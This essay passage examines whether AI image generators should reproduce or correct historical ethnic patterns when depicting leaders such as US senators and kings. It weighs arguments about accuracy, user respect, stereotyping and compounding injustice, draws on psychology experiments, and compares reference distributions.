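
Robertson objected that Gemini's pictures of 19th-century senators, besides being inaccurate, ended up "erasing a real history of race and gender discrimination". A viewer who sees women of colour in the Senate of that period has no reason to suspect that they were excluded from it.

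*Google has a history problem*, an essay in the British magazine The Critic, makes this case at more length. It argues that people can't challenge an injustice once it is hidden, and that a picture of the American founders as a mixed group hides it. If a Black woman could have been a founder, the essay reasons, then slavery, women's suffrage and the civil rights movement no longer make sense. It concludes that such pictures wrong the people they are meant to include, because they also leave out everyone who fought to be let in.

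Changing the ethnicity of historical figures can also misplace blame. Gemini drew the carmaker Henry Ford, who published four volumes of antisemitic writings, as a woman of colour. It also put Asian faces into German uniforms of the Second World War. The essay points out that this clears Ford and implicates people who had nothing to do with the Third Reich.

People worried about racism in AI have made similar points. Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025) recorded how 29 people reacted to different ways of generating images in *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*. One participant, looking at images of Second World War soldiers of various races and genders, feared that such pictures would feed "colorblind racism", roughly, dismissing racism by treating race as if it made no difference. In *Black Artists Say A.I. Shows Bias, With Algorithms Erasing Their History*, a 2023 newspaper report republished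 by America's Black Holocaust Museum, the artist Stephanie Dinkins warned that improvements to these systems can obscure deeper questions about discrimination. She wanted a system to know who Black people are "in nuanced ways", which a quota of darker faces wouldn't achieve.

Still, a child who sees only white men in a picture of the Senate of 1850 doesn't learn that law and custom kept everyone else out, and may conclude that nobody else was fit for the job. This seems to be the most serious problem for the argument, since an accurate picture shown without explanation can hide exclusion nearly as well as a false one.

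The Critic's partial answer is to show the founders together with the people they enslaved. The scene of Gillespie at the polling station also shows the exclusion as it happens. This is easier in text, where a story or biography can mention in a sentence who could not vote or stand for office. So the argument supports giving a fuller picture of the past, which takes more than switching off a diversity instruction.

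A more complete picture of history sometimes includes more non-white people. One participant in the study by Shaw and colleagues was making a collage about the women's suffrage movement and hesitated to include non-white women, because many American suffrage leaders held racist views. The participant changed their mind after reading about Black women who had led suffrage organisations of their own. Including them was accurate, and it made the racism of the wider movement easier to see.

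Depicting the American founding as racially mixed also has a sympathetic motive, since it might seem to offer Black and white Americans a shared national identity. Noahpinion's *This is not a good way to fight racism in America* (2024), an essay by the economics writer Noah Smith, describes how segregation and official discrimination made it hard for Black Americans to share such an identity long after slavery ended. Shaw and colleagues mention the acclaim for *Hamilton* as evidence that racially inaccurate casting isn't always a problem. *Hamilton*'s audience knows that the founders were white, and much of the effect depends on knowing it, but a pupil who gets a picture of a racially mixed Constitutional Convention from a chatbot may not know.

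### Respect for the user

Someone could be indifferent to history and still object to what Google did. The complaint is about whose picture it is:

1. A request expresses what the user wants to make.
2. A developer who silently adds an ethnicity to the request puts the developer's aim in place of the user's.
3. Users are entitled to pursue their own aims, at least when they harm nobody.
4. So developers should not make hidden changes to requests.

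Fortune (2024) interpreted a leaked letter from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as an admission that the company had betrayed its users' trust. Pichai himself made the narrower admission that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias".

Shaw and colleagues tested how this kind of change feels to the person making the picture. Each participant chose a subject involving people and used four interfaces in turn to build a collage of ten images. The plain interface sent the request straight to the image model. In the "diverse" interface, the language model GPT-3.5 first rewrote the request, following a leaked instruction, allegedly from DALL·E, to specify descent and gender for every person in every image. Participants reported significantly less control with the diverse interface than with the plain one, but did not find it significantly less appropriate. One participant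 who requested images of the Chinese Communist Revolution thought the people in them looked modern and out of place.

Another interface searched Wikipedia for controversies about the subject. Before drawing anything, it offered several interpretations the user might not expect, gave a reason for each, and let the user choose. The resulting images could also show non-white people where the user had imagined white ones. For "the signing of the Declaration of Independence", it used Haiti's declaration, and the participant was startled to realise that many nations have one. Yet 86% of participants ranked this interface above the "diverse" one for control, and on average participants rated their control higher with it than with the plain interface.

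People seem to have objected more to having no say than to the variety. The evidence is limited because all the participants were students at one American university and the rewriting applied to every image with people in it. A system that altered only open requests might annoy people less.

A user who types "a senator" hasn't specified an ethnicity, so there is none to override. A model that supplies a white senator fills in a missing detail just as much as one that supplies a Korean American senator. Defenders of the argument can reply that many users do have someone in mind, and that a hidden instruction makes that person harder to get because users can't see what to undo. That seems right, but it is an objection to hiding the change, and a visible setting would address it.

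Respect for the user can also count against the historical default. The Milwaukee Independent asked for a Black man and got a white one, without any diversity instruction interfering. Shaw and colleagues go further and argue that a user's first intention should not be final, because tools that only carry out intentions can entrench assumptions that users would question if they saw an alternative. Offering alternatives still respects users as long as they can refuse them.

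### Restraint

Advocates of restraint argue that widely used models may influence how people imagine a leader, and that nobody has given software companies the authority to redesign that image. Whatever its faults, the training data came from millions of people rather than one company's plan, so in their view developers should leave it alone and let the outputs follow it. Ben Thompson expressed the underlying worry in his technology newsletter, Stratechery, when he condemned Google's "shameful willingness to change the world's information" to avoid criticism.

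The problem is that nobody has untouched data to preserve. Someone has already chosen which web pages, image-text pairs and caption languages to keep, and someone also chooses the sampling settings, which can exaggerate a skew the model has learned. Raghavan's account of Gemini mentions tuning it both to avoid violent and sexually explicit images and to show a range of people. The critic Chris Gilliard, quoted in Mind Matters (2024), wrote that neither the bot nor its data will ever "comprehensively mirror reality" and that the product encodes its developers' priorities.

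Some of Google's conservative critics make arguments that support the same reply. *The World that Google Wants to See*, in First Things, quotes a writer named Askonas, who calls such companies' engineering choices "as much acts of persuasion as of prediction". This is as good a reason to distrust Google's filters and default settings as it is to distrust its diversity instruction.

A defender of restraint can grant all of this and still appeal to intentions. Discarding blurry photographs is a choice, but one made for reasons unrelated to ethnicity, whereas an instruction to vary people's descent is meant to change the ethnic mix. Most people see a moral difference between intending a result and causing it as a side effect. But that difference shrinks once the developer has measured the result. If an audit shows that a filter removes most photographs of Black politicians, a developer who keeps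 the filter has knowingly accepted that outcome.

Restraint is also hard to reconcile with the other reasons for preserving the pattern, because models left alone don't reliably reproduce it. The language models that van der Linden and colleagues tested, for example, gave white workers a smaller share than they have in US labour statistics. Making the outputs match the record would require adjusting those models, which restraint rules out. After these objections, the argument for restraint supports only a presumption that companies should make few deliberate choices about ethnicity and be open about the ones they make.

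### Which requests the arguments cover

The argument from accuracy applies to requests for named people or specific historical settings, whatever the ethnicity of the people involved. It applies to open requests only when the user wants information about real office-holders, and then it supports using current figures rather than historical ones. A picture of a Black George Washington doesn't deceive a user who explicitly asked for one, but it could deceive people who later see it without knowing about the request.

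Remembering exclusion matters most when a request specifies a historical setting or a named person, such as Ford, whose identity is part of the story. It also matters somewhat for the present, because pictures of perfectly mixed boardrooms could hide how uneven real ones still are. This concern applies only when viewers take the pictures as information, so it gives little reason to make the hero of a novel white.

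The argument from respect for the user applies to every request and is clearest when the user has stated an ethnicity. For open requests, it rules out hidden changes but lets developers offer variety that users can see and decline. Only the argument from restraint directly implies that developers should leave the ethnic mix of open requests alone, and it depends on a distinction between altered and unaltered data that doesn't hold, given how developers build these models.

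## The case for correcting the pattern

A user who asks for an image of "a senator" usually isn't trying to learn about the Senate, so accuracy seldom determines who the model should depict. People who favour correction argue that the historical pattern shouldn't determine it either. Some of their arguments are about what statistics can justify and what past injustice requires. Others are about how pictures affect the people who see them, and psychologists have tested several of these claims.

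### From a frequency to a default

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, the 18th-century philosopher David Hume complained about writers on morals who slip from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be without saying so. He thought the second kind of statement needed its own reason. Someone makes the same slip by reasoning that most senators have been white, so a picture of a senator should show a white person.

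The first half of that reasoning is true, but it only bears on what a picture should show if we add a premise, such as "pictures of officeholders should resemble past officeholders". That premise isn't obviously right. Most people who have been to space were men, but hardly anyone concludes that a picture book about an astronaut should have a male hero.

Developers can easily rely on such a premise without stating it. Training teaches a model to estimate what its data would contain, such as what a picture captioned "senator" would probably look like. When a company puts the model in a product, that estimate becomes the answer to a user's request, without anyone having to decide that the probable picture is also the right one to give. Auditors can do the same if they define bias as distance from census shares. A model that matches the census then gets a bias score of zero, which is easy to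 mistake for a finding that its outputs are as they should be.

Hume's point applies equally to correction. The injustice of past exclusion doesn't by itself determine what a picture of a senator should look like. So the argument removes a reason that people often treat as sufficient for preserving the pattern, but it doesn't support correcting it.

A defender of the pattern can reply that a model needs some default, and that a company at least didn't make up the historical frequency. This is reasonable if the default is harmless, but people who favor correction dispute that. Someone also has to choose which year's frequency to use, because Congress has become less white over time.

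Part of the temptation, I suspect many readers will recognise, is to treat the frequency as evidence of who is suited to lead.

The historical link between ethnicity and leadership is poor evidence of who was best able to lead, because law and custom decided who could compete for leadership positions.

### True statistics and invented people

In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin hosted a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington, the evening before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A white woman at the club handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Few of the club's members were Black and many of its staff were, so her guess had a statistical basis. But she overlooked that the attendants wore uniforms and Franklin did not.

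Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong in such cases. Rima Basu (2019), in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, argues that a belief about someone can wrong them even when the evidence supports it. Her example is the belief that a diner will tip badly, based on statistics about the diner's race. In her view, beliefs are subject to moral standards as well as standards of evidence.

The prompt "a senator" gives an image model no evidence about the individual. If 84 of 100 senators are white, the most accurate rule is to guess "white" every time, which is right 84% of the time but produces a Senate with no minority members. Guessing "white" at random 84% of the time reproduces the real mix but is right only about 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16², counting just two groups). Neither rule can be right or wrong about an invented senator, because there is no real person to compare the image with.

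Sarah-Jane Leslie's *The Original Sin of Cognition* (2017) suggests another way that a true statistic can mislead. It discusses generics, which are general statements without a number. People accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" although very few mosquitoes do. Someone who has seen many pictures of white senators may come to believe "senators are white" rather than "84% of senators are white", and then has no number to revise when the Senate changes. Leslie's most striking examples involve danger, though, so her work applies more directly to pictures that link an ethnic group with crime than to portraits of politicians.

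One objection is that Basu's argument applies only to real people, such as Franklin, and a portrait of an invented white man stereotypes nobody. Defenders of correction can answer that such portraits may lead viewers to mistake a real Black senator or executive for a member of staff, as happened to Franklin. That answer works only if pictures influence what viewers assume.

Tamar Gendler raises a harder problem in *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias* (2011), where she discusses Franklin's evening. In a society where race affects who gets which job, people who ignore base rates (how common something is overall) lose true and sometimes useful information. Those who absorb base rates either pick up associations that lead to mistakes, like the woman's at the club, or have to work to suppress those associations. Gendler argues that every option has a drawback, not that people should stereotype.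 By the same reasoning, a user who only ever saw evenly mixed senators would know less about the Senate.

Portraits convey base rates poorly, and a chatbot can give the figure to anyone who asks. But many people never ask, and they still form rough impressions from the pictures they see.

### Carrying an old wrong forward

In the 1990s, some American insurers refused to cover women whose partners had beaten them, because these women were more likely to be hurt again. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman examined the practice in *Is Actuarially Fair Insurance Pricing Actually Fair?* (1997). The insurers' prediction may have been sound, but refusing coverage added to the harm that someone else had already done to these women. In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2018), Hellman argues from cases like this that people who had no part in an injustice still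 have a reason not to make its effects worse, although other considerations can outweigh it.

Roughly the same principle applies to image models. For much of American history, officials and mobs kept Black citizens from voting and holding office, and the records that models learn from reflect this. When a model then draws another white senator, the groups that were kept out appear less often in one more place where people get their idea of a leader. This can happen without any prejudice at the company, which still has a reason to avoid adding to the original wrong even though it didn't commit it.

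The argument's last step is its weak point. The woman in Hellman's example lost her insurance, but it is much less clear what anyone loses when a model draws a white senator. Corvi and colleagues' definition would count reproducing the hierarchy as a harm in itself, but that assumes the point in dispute. A better reply is that generated images accumulate online, where developers may collect them to train later models and viewers may learn from them. Both effects could turn out to be small.

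Critics can also object that the principle covers too much. Nearly every historical record reflects some injustice, including the Senate's own photo archive, and nobody thinks archivists should alter those photos. But an archive records who was there, whereas a model answering an open request makes a new choice based on the old exclusion. The principle therefore applies mainly to open requests and not to historically fixed ones, which is close to the distinction in the accuracy argument.

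This argument also applies more strongly to some groups than to others. A group that has had few senators because few of its members lived in the country has a weaker claim on this ground than a group whose members were barred from voting. The difference can be hard to establish, because a small population can itself result from exclusion. American law, for example, restricted Asian immigration and citizenship for decades.

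### What people assume about leaders

The arguments about stereotypes and compounding both depend on what viewers believe, so it matters what people assume before they see a model's output. Psychologists call the traits people associate with a typical leader a "prototype". According to leadership categorisation theory, which *Think leader, think white?* (2014) applies to ethnicity, people judge someone's leadership more favourably when that person fits the prototype. If whiteness is part of the prototype, white candidates start with an advantage.

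In *The White Standard*, Rosette, Leonardelli and Phillips (2008) tested whether people assume that leaders are white. They gave participants news reports and performance reviews from a fictitious company and asked them to guess the race of the people described. Discover's *Do Americans Expect Their Business Leaders to Be White?* reports that up to 72% guessed that those in power were white, even when they had read that most of the company's staff belonged to another group. Fuqua School of Business' *Americans Expect Business Leaders To Be White, And White Leaders To Succeed* reports that participants from racial minorities assumed a white leader as often as white participants did.

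The result has not held up well in its original form. Ubaka and colleagues failed to replicate it in 2022, and so did Rosette herself, with Petsko, in *Are Leaders Still Presumed White by Default?* (2023). In that study, 735 people read the original article, which contained an interview with either a "leader" or an "employee". Of those who read about a leader, 83% took the person to be white, compared with 78% of those who read about an employee. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.158), and the 95% confidence interval ran from 2 points in the opposite direction to 9 points in the expected one.

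Participants still tended to assume people were white, whether or not they were leaders. Even among those told that only 20% of the company was white, 62% thought the interviewee was white. This is similar to the image models that drew mostly white faces in every occupation, not just leadership roles.

Petsko and Rosette then ran two experiments, with 253 and 300 people, that measured the association between leadership and whiteness without asking about race directly. In one, participants chose repeatedly between pairs of faces, which lets researchers build up a picture of what people have in mind. The other tested whether people credited leaders with traits stereotypically associated with white people. The association appeared in these experiments, and Petsko and Rosette conclude that people still hold it but avoid expressing it.

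Other indirect tests had similar results. *Think leader, think white?* used a timed sorting task in which faster responses suggest a stronger mental link. Both white and ethnic minority participants responded faster when white names shared a key with leadership roles. *The look of a leader*, by Akinola, Slepian and Sun, used face choices like those in Petsko and Rosette's experiment. Columbia Business School reports that participants consistently picked whiter and more male faces as leaders.

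Some of this may not be prejudice. Petsko and Rosette cite a 2020 New York Times list of 922 powerful Americans, 80% of whom were white, so someone who pictures a white leader may have noticed that most leaders are white. Expectations also seem to depend on the role. *The non-White standard* (2024) examines leaders of diversity programmes, a position that people tend to associate with non-white candidates. The prototype may therefore partly be knowledge of base rates, which Gendler thinks people are worse off giving up, but it can still disadvantage candidates who don't fit it.

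### What pictures do to viewers

A prototype could come from news, family or work, and the studies above don't show that pictures created it. Other experiments change the pictures and measure the effects.

Metaxa and colleagues (2021), in *An Image of Society*, studied image search rather than generated images. They compared search results for common occupations with the US workforce of 2020. For an occupation in which 22% of workers were people of colour, the results showed 16%. They then showed people results with different proportions of women and people of colour, and asked what they thought of the occupation and whether they felt they would belong in it. The racial mix of the results affected their answers, as did their own race and gender. A sense of belonging is closer to what advocates of correction care about than a guess at a percentage, although feeling that one would belong in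 an occupation is not the same as deciding to apply for a job.

AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) report the most direct test with AI faces in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*. They recruited English-speaking US residents online, aiming for the 135 people they calculated they needed to detect a medium-sized effect. Each participant saw six faces of chefs, dietitians or journalists, either all white or one from each of six racial groups. Participants noted each person's age, gender and race, then estimated what percentage of people in that profession in the US are white. A separate group of 135 made the same estimate without seeing any pictures.

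The mixed faces lowered people's estimates of the white share, while the all-white faces had no significant effect. Whether the researchers described the pictures as AI-generated or as an artist's work made no difference.

The mixed set changed participants' answers, so pictures can have an influence, and indifference to the pattern looks hard to defend. Yet the skewed pictures, which worry advocates of correction, did no measurable damage here. Perhaps participants already thought of these professions as mostly white, in which case six more white faces would not have changed their view. The study's purpose was also fairly easy to guess, since participants had to label the race of six people just before answering a question about race.

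Skewed pictures did affect participants' estimates in two of the team's other experiments, which were about stereotypes of an ethnic group rather than its share of a profession. After seeing six bearded Middle Eastern men, participants gave higher estimates of how many Middle Eastern men have beards. Pictures of women who all wore head coverings had a similar effect on estimates about women.

None of those professions involves much authority. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot studied a job closer to leadership, that of financial manager. Stable Diffusion drew 85% of financial managers as white men. In an experiment with 100 people, participants looked at photographs of six real faces and clicked on the person most likely to be a financial manager. They did this 100 times, then saw AI-generated financial managers,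 three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task. A control group saw abstract patterns instead of the AI-generated images. The table shows how often participants chose each face.

| Face | Before AI images | After AI images | Change | Change in control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 32.4% | 38.2% | +5.8 points | −1.1 points |
| White woman | 14.9% | 14.4% | −0.5 points | −0.3 points |
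| Asian man | 14.7% | 14.6% | −0.1 points | −0.8 points |
| Asian woman | 20.2% | 17.1% | −3.1 points | −0.8 points |
| Black man | 6.6% | 5.6% | −1.0 points | +0.5 points |
| Black woman | 11.1% | 10.1% | −1.0 points | +2.5 points |

The rise for white men was 0.46 standard deviations larger than in the control group, a moderate effect for such brief exposure. It is harder to say how much of the rise concerns ethnicity, because white women gained nothing and most of what white men gained came from women of all groups. In comparisons among men only, which remove the influence of gender, the shift towards white men was statistically significant relative to Black men but narrowly missed significance relative to Asian men. Participants repeated the task right after seeing the images, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts.

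There is more evidence on gender. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) examined how skewed search results affect people. In three studies, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) showed mock search results for little-known professions to 130, 137 and 128 participants. According to the Institute for Public Relations, more balanced results made people more likely to think that women dominated the profession, and affected whom they chose to hire. Guilbeault and colleagues found that searching for images strengthened people's gender associations more than searching for text did, and the Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that the bias was still detectable three days later.

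These studies make it more plausible that pictures of leaders affect beliefs about ethnicity, but their effect sizes can't be assumed to apply. Vlasceanu and Amodio chose professions that participants knew little about, whereas most Americans already have some idea of what senators look like. In the United States, a set of pictures can be both balanced and representative by gender, because men and women each make up about half the population, but not by ethnicity, because ethnic groups differ in size. Viewers also disagree more about a face's ethnicity than its gender, especially about which faces look Hispanic, and a picture is unlikely to change someone's view of a group they don't recognise in it.

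### Whether correction hides present inequality

If mixed pictures lower people's estimates of how white a profession is, they may also make it look fairer than it is. Someone who believes that company boards are already mixed has less reason to ask why they aren't. This is the present-day version of the worry about forgetting past exclusion, and AlDahoul and colleagues' experiment gives it some support. A lower estimate is an improvement only if the earlier one was too high, so the lower estimates they found are not necessarily the reduction in bias they describe. A set with one white face in six doesn't resemble any profession in the country as a whole.

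Glickman and Sharot's other results support the same conclusion. In an unrelated task, 120 people estimated what share of moving dots were travelling to the right. After they worked with an algorithm that was always correct, the average error in their own judgements fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Judging dots is very different from judging who becomes a senator, but if people learn frequencies from whatever a system shows them, they would learn the wrong ones from an evenly mixed set of senators.

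Advocates of correction can reply that they want people to believe that a journalist could well be Black, which is true and worth knowing. A person can believe this without also believing the false claim that few journalists are white. But the experiments with mixed pictures measured beliefs about the makeup of the workforce. The studies of leader prototypes come closer to the belief advocates care about, but they didn't test whether mixed pictures change those prototypes. The hope that correction can weaken the prototype without distorting beliefs about the workforce is reasonable but still untested.

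This objection, like the worry about forgetting, matters mainly when viewers take the pictures as information. A modest correction also hides less than an equal split does, so the objection is more a reason to limit correction than to reject it.

### Tokenism

Another complaint is that a company can easily put a Black chief executive in every second picture without promoting anyone, and that the pictures may then take the place of promotions. In September 2026, Stanford University removed banners after someone used AI to replace a Hispanic student in a dining-hall photograph with an invented Black woman, as ABC News reported in *Students outraged after Stanford University uses AI to alter race* (2026). The student, Billy Ramirez, told CNN that he was upset about his "Latino identity kind of being erased", according to Raw Story's *Stanford caught in 'perfect storm' over fabricated diversity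 photo* (2026).

False diversity in an advertisement is dishonest because it misrepresents a particular institution. An illustration of "a chief executive" doesn't represent a particular institution or take a real person's place. The same objection applies if a firm with an all-white board uses the illustration in its recruitment brochure, but the developer can't always foresee that use, and the firm bears most of the blame.

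Tokenism can also mean including members of a group without much interest in what they are like. AlDahoul and colleagues found signs of this in Stable Diffusion XL. They generated 1,000 images for each of six racial groups and measured how closely the faces in each group resembled one another, on a scale where 1 means identical. Middle Eastern faces varied the least, with an average similarity of 0.61, and White faces varied the most. The Middle Eastern men tended to have the same beard, skin tone and traditional dress. Using such a model to show more Middle Eastern leaders would repeat one stereotype. When the team retrained the model on more varied photographs, the average similarity of Middle Eastern faces fell to 0.41, so developers can reduce this defect.

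### People as samples of a group

Correcting the pattern can seem to repeat the fault it is meant to fix, which is treating people as representatives of a category. Its advocates object when people see Franklin as a typical Black man in a club rather than as himself, but they also ask a model to produce a certain percentage of Black senators.

Erin Beeghly's *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (2018) helps show why this is less damaging than it sounds. She examines the popular theory that stereotyping is wrong because it fails to treat people as individuals, and rejects it on every reading she considers. People often rely on group membership without wronging anyone, as when a doctor offers a screening test to everyone over a certain age. Thinking in percentages therefore isn't enough to show that a developer has wronged anyone. Moreover, an invented senator isn't an individual until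 the model draws one, and a developer who preserves the historical pattern is accepting a percentage too.

The objection is stronger when applied to what the model writes after assigning an ethnicity. A corrected model could give its senators stock life stories, as the models in *Insidious by Design* did with Black African characters. Its Korean American senators might always have immigrant parents with a shop, and its Black senators might always have come up through the civil rights movement. An audit that counted ethnicities would miss that only the white senators were written as caring mainly about issues unrelated to their ethnicity, such as farm subsidies.

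## Which past or population should serve as the reference

A developer who wants a model to preserve the historical pattern has to choose a period. The US Senate had no Black members in 1850 and has five in 2026, so the choice affects what the model shows. Correcting the pattern also requires a target, because "more varied than the past" could mean anything from one more minority leader in a hundred to an even split.

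Whether developers preserve or correct historical patterns, they need a reference distribution, meaning the share of each ethnic group that outputs should match or that an auditor compares them with. If a company leaves its model alone, the reference is whatever mix the training data and sampling settings produce.

### The candidates

| Reference | What it claims to represent | What it needs | What counts against it |
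|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | What the model learned from | Ethnicity labels for millions of captioned pictures | Nobody chose the pictures to represent leaders |
| Surviving record | The past, as far as traces of it remain | Catalogues of portraits, photographs and papers | Many leaders left few traces, and some portraits are false |
| Office-holders at a stated place and time | The real membership, such as the Senate of 1850 | A membership list with biographies | It suits only requests that name or imply a place and time |
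| All office-holders to date | The whole history of the office | A complete list since the office began | It pools periods with very different laws |
| Present office-holders | The office today | A current membership list | It shifts with elections and still carries effects of past exclusion |
| Present population | The public that leaders come from | A census | It would misinform anyone curious about who holds the office |
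| Equal shares | A world in which no group counts for more than another | A list of groups | The result depends on how someone draws up the list |
| Shares without discrimination | The office after a fairer history | A model of events that never happened | Nobody can check it |

The training data are the right comparison for checking whether a model has exaggerated what it learned. But they are an odd target for its output, because the mix of people in them is mostly a by-product of decisions about other things.

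Equal shares require no facts about the world, but they may be less neutral than they look because they depend on a list of groups, and auditors use different lists. Each group gets 25% of the pictures with the four groups in *BAFIS*, and about 14% with the seven that OpenAI used. Three of those seven (East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian) fall under "Asian" in the US census, so an even seven-way split would make about 43 in every 100 pictured senators Asian, while the real Senate has three Asian American or Pacific Islander members.

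Counts of real people depend on categories too. In its figures for Congress, Pew Research Center leaves Portuguese Americans out of the Hispanic group and counts lawmakers of Middle Eastern descent under whichever race they identify with. It counts multiracial lawmakers in every group they belong to, so the group counts can add up to more than the total number of lawmakers. Anyone using these figures to set targets for generated images has to decide how to handle the overlap.

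Nizam and Davis do not treat any reference as universal, and their software lets users pick the target. The choice of reference makes a large difference.

### One hundred United States senators

If a user asks for 100 separate images of "a United States senator", the expected number of Black senators is 100 times the Black share of the reference.

| Reference | Black share | Expected Black senators in 100 images |
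|---|---|---|
| Senate of 1850 | 0 of about 60 | 0 |
| All senators to date | 14 of 2,018 | 0.7 |
| Current Senate | 5 of 100 | 5 |
| Senate from January 2027 | 7 of 100 | 7 |
| Present population, all ages | About 14% | 14 |
| Equal shares among five groups | 1 in 5 | 20 |

The figure for 1850 is certain because the first Black senator, Hiram Revels of Mississippi, took office in 1870, according to the U.S. Senate's *First African American Senator*. The U.S. Senate's *Desk Occupants* lists 14 Black senators, five of whom are still serving. The total of 2,018 senators comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025). Too few senators have joined since that count to change the result.

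Political Wire's *Black Political Power Reaches New Heights* (2026) reports that seven Black senators will serve together from January 2027, because Scott Colom of Mississippi and Juliana Stratton of Illinois won seats in November. The population share comes from *Black Representation in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) by the Joint Center, a Washington think tank, and covers all ages. Black Americans are younger on average than the rest of the country, so the expected number for adults alone would be slightly lower, probably 12 or 13. The five groups in the last row are white, Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American.

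A developer who used all senators to date as the reference would get images very close to the Senate of 1850, which had no Black members. At a share of 0.7%, about half of all sets of 100 images would contain no Black senator. Counting years in office instead of people lowers the share to 0.4%, because Black senators have served roughly 70 of about 18,500 total years. Either way, the share changes so slowly that it will stay below 1% even after Colom and Stratton arrive.

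The current Senate has the opposite problem because its makeup keeps changing. No African Americans sat in the Senate of 2011–2013 when the Congressional Research Service (2012) reported on it, so the expected number has since gone from 0 to 5 and will soon reach 7. Smaller changes can happen within weeks. Pew Research Center counted seven Hispanic senators on 3 January 2025, but by May the Congressional Research Service counted six because Marco Rubio had left to become secretary of state. A developer who uses present office-holders as the reference needs to keep the figures up to date.

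### A shortfall or an excess

If a model drew 8 Black senators in those 100 images, a critic could fairly call that too many or too few, depending on the reference. The matching number would be about 1 based on all senators in history, 5 based on the current Senate, 14 based on the population, and 20 based on an even split among five groups.

The choice of reference also changes how real results are judged. Gupta and Brown found that women appeared in 12% to 20% of the pictures of pilots produced by three earlier versions of Stable Diffusion. That is too many if the reference is the share of American pilots who are women, which is 9%, but far too few if the reference is an even split. Gupta and Brown report both kinds of comparison.

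Findings that hold under every plausible reference deserve more trust. The same study asked models for pictures of "a cleaner", which could mean several jobs. Women are about 29% of janitors and building cleaners, 89% of maids and housekeepers, and 46% of the two groups combined. The models drew women in 8% to 20% of the pictures, which is too few by any of these figures, although the size of the shortfall depends greatly on which one is used.

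When a user in 2026 asks for a "United States senator" without further context, most of the serious disagreement is probably over whether the results should match the current Senate, with about 5 Black senators in 100, or the US population, which would mean about 14. The difference matters, but it is much smaller than the difference between "all white" and "evenly mixed." Few people want the Senate of 1850 unless they ask for it, and there is little argument for an even split beyond its simplicity.

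### A king

Unlike the request for a senator, a request for "a king" names no country, so the result can depend entirely on the choice of region. Eighteen countries have a king of their own, counting Malaysia's elected monarch but not sultans, emirs or emperors.

| Region | Countries | Kings | Expected Black kings in 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden, United Kingdom | 7 | 0 |
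| Middle East and North Africa | Bahrain, Jordan, Morocco, Saudi Arabia | 4 | 0 |
| Southern Africa | Eswatini, Lesotho | 2 | 100 |
| Asia and the Pacific | Bhutan, Cambodia, Malaysia, Thailand, Tonga | 5 | 0 |
| World | All of the above | 18 | 11 |

On this count, 39% of the world's kings are European. But Charles III is also king of Canada, Australia and about a dozen other countries. Counting him once for each country he reigns over raises the European share to roughly two thirds.

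Leaders are harder to count further back in time. West and Central Africa had many kingdoms, including Kongo, Dahomey and Asante, but nobody has a complete list of their rulers, who are much less well documented than the kings of France. Even a request for "a senator" is ambiguous if the user leaves out "United States", since Nigeria has a senate with 109 seats.

In a generated picture of a king, the clothing often implies a region. A jewelled crown and an ermine cloak place him in Europe, where a white face is historically accurate. A developer who wants more variety could therefore vary the whole setting, so that some pictures show an Asante king with gold ornaments or a Thai king in court dress. People who care about accuracy would have much less to object to than if only the king's ethnicity changed.

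### The reference-class problem

Philosophers and statisticians call the difficulty behind these examples the reference-class problem. The English logician John Venn described it in 1866. Anything has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes, and a trait can be common in one class and rare in another.

The reference for depicting senators could be the Senate, the American population, or a group in between, such as people of a similar age or profession. The Constitution requires senators to be at least 30, and their average age when the current Congress began was 63.9, according to the Congressional Research Service. Nearly half (47%) have practised law. Americans in their sixties and American lawyers are both whiter than the country as a whole, so either group would be a whiter reference than the general population.

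Senators also represent states, so a request for "a senator from California" calls for different reference figures from a request for "an American senator". The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that people of colour are 67% of California's population and 52% of the state's members of Congress.

Forecasters also have to choose a reference class, but they can test their choice. If one insurer sets prices by age and another by postcode, both can wait to see whose predictions are more accurate. A developer can't do this for an invented senator, because no later event can show that the developer picked the wrong class.

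The remaining basis for choosing a reference is the purpose of the request. Users seldom state that purpose, so a developer often has to pick one reference for people who want different things.

### Why the record is not the past

Surviving pictures and documents are not a fair sample of the past, so a developer who wants to follow history cannot avoid these choices by using whatever has survived.

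Michel-Rolph Trouillot, a Haitian anthropologist, argued in *Silencing the Past* (1995) that silences enter history at four points: when people make sources, when someone collects them into archives, when a writer uses the archives to tell a story, and when people decide in hindsight which stories matter. One of his cases is Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci, an African-born colonel in the Haitian Revolution. A rival, Henry Christophe, had him killed, later became king of northern Haiti, and built a palace called Sans-Souci near the site of the killing. Writers have described the palace many times, often tracing its name to the Prussian king's palace at Potsdam, but have written much less about the colonel.

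Gaps of this kind in the record matter little for an office like senator, because the Senate has a complete list of its members, including all 14 Black senators. They matter a great deal for leadership outside office. During the 1850s Revels preached to free and enslaved people in several states and, as the U.S. Senate recounts, secretly helped people escape slavery. Secrecy kept him safe, but it also meant that this part of his leadership left fewer records than his year in the Senate did. A model asked for "an American leader of the 1850s" has therefore learned mainly from records of people who could lead in public.

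Historical records can also misrepresent their subjects. In Greek myth, Andromeda is an Ethiopian princess, and some artists showed her as Black, but many Renaissance painters made her white. In a painting from the 1510s, Piero di Cosimo gave her paler skin than anyone around her, including her parents. The Queen of Sheba went through a similar change. Historians call this practice whitewashing. A model that learns from such paintings learns what European painters and their patrons preferred, which isn't what a user asking about Andromeda wants to know.

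Surviving pictures can overstate a group's share of leaders as well as understate it. From the 15th century on, European painters commonly showed one of the three kings at the birth of Jesus as a Black man. A count of kings in European paintings would therefore include quite a few Black kings, although none ruled a European country at the time. Anyone who uses these pictures as a reference needs to know why people made them, and that information is rarely in the caption.

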